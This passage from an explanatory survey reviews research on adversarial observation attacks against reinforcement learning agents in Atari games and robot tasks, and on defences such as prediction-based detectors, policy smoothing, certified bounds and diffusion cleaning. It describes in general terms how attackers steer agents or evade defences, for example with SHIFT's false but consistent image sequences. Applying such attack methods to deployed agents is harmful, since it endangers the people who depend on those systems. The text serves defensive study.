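The tests used DQN agents playing Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. The attacker perturbed each observation with probability one half, using the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version or the Carlini and Wagner method. Only perturbations that changed the agent's action counted as attacks, because including failed ones could have made the detector look better than it was. In all five games, the detector did better than three detectors designed for image classifiers, which examine one image at a time. The paper reports these results as curves and gives no overall detection rate.

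In a second test, the attacker perturbed 200 frames in a row, paused, then started again. The distance closely followed the periods of attack in the three games shown. At 15 frames a second, 200 frames last about 13 seconds, compared with eight seconds for the longest enchanting attack.

Acting on the predicted frame also kept the agents' scores high when the attacker perturbed a large share of the steps. Agents that took a random action after each alarm did much worse. False alarms should do little harm as long as the predictions are good, because the predicted frame is then nearly the same as the real one.

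A detector can prevent steering even if it misses many of the forced actions. In the corridor from the planning example, the agent has 40 moves and the target is 20 cells away, so an attacker who can force every action always gets the agent there. If a detector catches 30% of the forced actions at random, and the agent moves back one cell each time one is caught, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 31%. If the detector catches half of them, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

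Close decisions are harder to protect. If the predicted frame gives "up" 36%, "down" 33% and "stay" 31%, the attacker can make a DQN go down by swapping the first two values. The distance is then only 0.06, which is probably below any practical threshold. An attacker could look for a route that requires changing only close decisions, but could then steer the agent to fewer targets.

### Does detection fail where steering fails?

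*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* attributes the enchanting attack's weaker results in Seaquest and Chopper Command to random enemies, which made the predictions less accurate. The detector relies on similar predictions, so it might struggle in the same two games. Lin, Liu and colleagues report no such failure, and their detector did better than the other three in both games, although this doesn't show that it worked as well there as in Pong.

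They studied the effect of prediction accuracy only in Pong. They saved the prediction network at six points in its training, between 40,000 and 640,000 iterations, and the more accurate versions detected attacks better. The detector therefore depends on good predictions, but the experiment doesn't show whether random enemies make the predictions too poor to detect attacks.

The detector should have less trouble than the attack because it predicts only one step ahead, or a fifteenth of a second, while an attack with a horizon of 20 predicts more than a second ahead. An enemy already on the screen hardly moves in one step. An enemy that has just entered would be missing from the prediction and could cause a false alarm, but the next prediction would include it.

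### An attacker who knows about the detector

In all these tests, the attacker knew the policy but not that there was a detector. Lin, Liu and colleagues call defence against an attacker who knows about the detector an open problem. Such an attacker could start perturbing frames earlier to mislead the prediction network as well, but the researchers expect this to make the attack easier to spot because it would have to alter more frames. The attacker could also try to make the network predict a frame that fools the policy. The researchers knew of no prediction network that could produce such a frame, but they tested neither strategy.

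### Training a policy that changes its actions less

A defender can also train the policy so that small changes to its input hardly affect its actions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) provided a theory for this approach. Its state-adversarial Markov decision process adds an attacker $\nu$ to the usual model of an agent and its environment. When the true state is $s$, the attacker shows the agent a false state $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, which usually contains only states close to $s$.

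In this model, there may be no policy that is best in every state against its own strongest attacker. Acting at random can be an advantage. In one example with three states, the attacker shows the agent the wrong states and reduces the reward of the policy that is optimal without an attacker to zero. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some reward.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward an attacker can take away:

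$$\max_s \left[ V(s) - \tilde V(s) \right] \;\le\; \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

$V$ is the expected return without an attack, and $\tilde V$ is the expected return under the strongest attack. $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is half the distance that the detector uses. The constant is $\alpha = 2\left[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right] R_{max}$, where $R_{max}$ is the largest possible absolute reward in one step.

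With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800. The return always lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower it by more than 200. The limit is therefore informative only if $D_{TV}$ never exceeds about 1%. A DQN picks one action with certainty, so $D_{TV}$ is 1 in any state where a perturbation changes the action, and a single such state makes the limit useless.

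The result is more useful as a guide to training. For each state the agent visits, the training program looks for the permitted false state that changes the action probabilities most, and adds a penalty for that change. Researchers call this policy smoothing. Zhang and colleagues tested it in ten environments, including Atari games, and found that it significantly improved resistance to strong white-box attacks that lower the reward. For comparison, they cite earlier work in which training a Pong agent on perturbed observations raised its score under attack only from −21 to −5, where a perfect score is +21.

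### When a reward guarantee doesn't prevent steering

Certified defences go further by proving that the agent's reward will stay above some minimum under any permitted perturbation. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends such guarantees to risk-sensitive measures of performance, which can give bad outcomes more weight. The guarantee covers only the agent's reward, and steering the agent to the attacker's target may reduce that reward very little.

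Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses one for every step. Its usual route takes 20 steps, so it scores 80. A certificate guarantees an average score of at least 70 under attack. If the attacker leads the robot past a particular shop, which adds five steps, the robot scores 75. The attacker can therefore steer the robot there on every delivery without violating the guarantee.

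The certificate does limit steering toward low-scoring targets. If a crash scores −100, the attacker can't cause one on every trip, but it could still cause one on about 5.5% of trips because the average score would stay just above 70. A guarantee that gives more weight to the worst trips could rule this out, but it wouldn't prevent the detour.

### Limiting the attacker's gain

Yamabe and colleagues limit the attacker's gain instead of the agent's loss. Their Time-Discounted Robust Training, presented at ICLR 2026, is by their account the first defence designed for behaviour-targeted attacks. The defender can't know the attacker's goal in advance, so they proved a limit for any attacker reward that never exceeds a size $\bar R$:

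$$G^2 \le \frac{2 \bar R^2}{1-\gamma} \left( D_0 + \gamma D_1 + \gamma^2 D_2 + \dots \right)$$

$G$ is how much the attack raises the attacker's average reward per step, with later steps discounted. $D_t$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence at step $t$, another measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. It compares the agent's normal action probabilities with those under attack, averaged over the states that the undisturbed agent reaches at that step. An attacker that can barely change the agent's actions can't gain much, whatever its goal.

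The factor $\gamma^t$ in front of each $D_t$ gives early steps the most weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a change at step 100 counts for 37% of the same change at the start, and a change at step 300 for 5%. An early wrong action can affect more of the episode than a late one. The training method therefore multiplies the smoothing penalty by $\gamma^t$, which leaves the agent freer to react to what it observes later in the episode.

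Yamabe and colleagues tested it on the ten Meta-World robot-arm tasks they had used for their Behavior Imitation Attack. They ran six attacks against each agent and recorded the highest reward that any of them achieved on the attacker's task. These are the averages over the tasks:

| Training method | Attacker's reward, all ten tasks | Without drawer-close |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3,229 | 3,058 |
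| Adversarial training (ATLA) | 2,849 | 2,626 |
| Adversarial training (PA-ATLA) | 2,453 | 2,185 |
| Limiting the loss of reward (RAD) | 2,349 | 2,100 |
| Smoothing in critical states (WocaR) | 1,687 | 1,333 |
| Uniform smoothing (SA-PPO) | 765 | 849 |
| Time-discounted smoothing | 1,282 | 884 |

A policy trained directly for the attacker's tasks earned a reward of about 4,545. Adversarial training, which trains the agent while an attacker tries to lower its reward, helped only a little. Yamabe and colleagues point out that this training prepares the agent for one kind of attack, and that the defender can't anticipate which behaviour another attacker will want.

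Without an attack, the agents with time-discounted smoothing did an average of 28.2% better on their own tasks than those with uniform smoothing. The median of the ten gains was about 13%, and two tasks improved by 82.5% and 96.5%.

Time-discounted and uniform smoothing were similarly robust in nine of the ten tasks. In the tenth, closing a drawer, the attacker earned 4,860 points against time-discounted smoothing and only 4 against uniform smoothing. This task also had the 96.5% gain in normal performance, so the trade-off between robustness and performance remained. Yamabe and colleagues note that their method provides no certified guarantee.

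### Would the limit cover a target state?

Yamabe and colleagues leave enchanting attacks out of their study, but their mathematics can describe one. The attacker's reward can be 1 if the agent is in the target state at step $H$, and 0 otherwise. If the state includes a step counter, which the agent's policy can ignore, this is a bounded reward and the limit applies.

In this form, however, the limit is practically useless. $G$ averages the attacker's reward over the whole episode, and the attacker in an enchanting attack gets a reward at only one step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a horizon of 40, even an attack that always succeeds adds only about 0.0067 to the average, so the limit rules nothing out unless it is below that.

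Standard inequalities give a more direct result. If $\Delta P$ is the increase in the agent's chance of being in the target state at step $H$, and $D_t$ is the same divergence as before, then

$$\Delta P \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2} \left( D_0 + D_1 + \dots + D_{H-1} \right)}$$

The average divergence per step must stay below 0.0005 to keep the increase below ten percentage points over 40 steps. The probability of an action could then rise from 50% to only about 51.6%. Few useful policies are likely to be that insensitive to their input. For a DQN, a single changed action makes the divergence infinite, so the result provides no guarantee.

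This formula weights all steps before $H$ equally. An enchanting attack can start at any time, and Lin and colleagues started some of theirs 90% of the way through an average episode. Time-discounted training smooths the policy least at that stage, so uniform smoothing may protect better against attacks that start late. No experiment has compared the two methods against such attacks.

### Cleaning the observation

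Another approach is to remove the perturbation before the policy receives the image. Diffusion models suit this task because they work by removing noise. DMBP, one such defence, uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true state from recent observations. DP-DQN combines a similar model with a cautious policy. Yamabe and colleagues point out that one cleaning model can protect many policies without retraining them, but it adds computation before every action.

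These defences work well against small perturbations. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, a DP-DQN agent playing Freeway scored between 28.5 and 30.8 under seven attacks that added limited noise, compared with 34.1 for an undefended agent that was not attacked. Even perturbations of 15 grey levels changed the defended agent's action in only about 3% to 10% of steps.

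The same paper introduces an attack called SHIFT, which changes what the picture shows instead of adding noise. One version can remove a pedestrian from a driving agent's view. A second shows the agent a consistent but imaginary course of events, such as a car that has already passed the crossing. The second version cut the DP-DQN agent's Freeway score to 10.6 and changed its action in 51% of steps. In Pong, where the undefended agent won 21–0 without an attack, the DMBP agent's average score fell to −14.0 under the first version and −20.6 under the second.

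Smoothing failed in Pong too, with scores close to −21. A smoothed policy learns to ignore small changes, but a missing pedestrian is a large change that the policy is supposed to react to. A cleaning model has a related problem. It removes what looks unnatural, but the altered picture looks natural.

A consistent imaginary sequence would also be difficult for the 2017 detector to catch, because it makes its predictions from the frames the agent received. If these all come from the same false sequence, the next frame may fit the prediction. But a single true observation can expose the deception, as the paper acknowledges, so a second sensor that the attacker doesn't control could help. SHIFT is designed only to lower the agent's reward, and its results don't show that an attacker could use such sequences to steer the agent to a chosen state.

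### Keeping track of where the agent could be

An agent can also use its memory to limit what an attacker can make it believe. If the agent in the corridor knows that it started at cell 0 and moved right, it must be at cell +1, whatever the picture shows. In a less predictable environment, the agent can keep a set $M$ of all the states consistent with its past actions and observations. It then picks the action with the best worst-case value:

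$$a = \arg\max_a \min_{m \in M} Q(m, a)$$

In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested whether the protection comes from this rule or from training the Q-values with similar worst-case reasoning. They tried each set of learned Q-values with the worst-case rule and with the ordinary rule of picking the action with the highest Q-value. In two grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, most of the protection came from the worst-case rule.

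In a small grid world with continuous positions, each agent faced an attacker matched to it. The attack reduced the ordinary agent's average score from 4.1 to −20.8, and that of an agent with the worst-case rule from 3.7 to 2.0. On a grid of 25 cells, the rule was far too cautious. Even without an attacker, the agent ran out of time in about 70% of episodes because its set of possible states rarely narrowed to a single cell. It scored −687 on average, compared with 7 for the ordinary agent.

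Test results can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. In the same experiment, the cautious agent scored an average of −159 against attackers that couldn't see its set of possible states, and −435 against attackers that could. Lin, Liu and colleagues did not test their detector against an attacker with comparable information.

The rule also protects only the agent's own reward. If the detour past the shop appears to reduce the delivery robot's reward only slightly in every possible state, the robot has little reason to avoid it based on the worst-case value.

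### Other results from 2026

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* improves adversarial training by adapting the strength of the attack to the situation. The attack always leaves the agent able to earn a set share of the difference between its normal and worst-case returns. On a simulated running robot, agents trained against one fixed strength mainly resisted attacks of about that strength. Agents trained with the adaptive method resisted a wider range of strengths, with the best results when the share was 60%.

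*RoAd-RL* compared 192 combinations of attacks and defences in a moon-landing game and a driving simulator. Some common defences did more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop. Temporal smoothing, which averages the last few observations, performed consistently well. Averaging weakens perturbations that change from step to step, as they often do in an enchanting attack. It would do little against patches that stay the same for many steps, like those Yin and colleagues used to take over robots.

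In both papers, the attacks were meant only to make the agent perform worse. None of the researchers in this section tested a defence against an attacker with a chosen target state. Yamabe and colleagues came closest, because some of their attacker's tasks, such as closing a window, require moving an object to a particular position. In 2017, Lin, Liu and colleagues described an enchanting attack in one paper and a detector in another, and four of the five games appear in both. However, they tested the detector only against attacks on individual actions.
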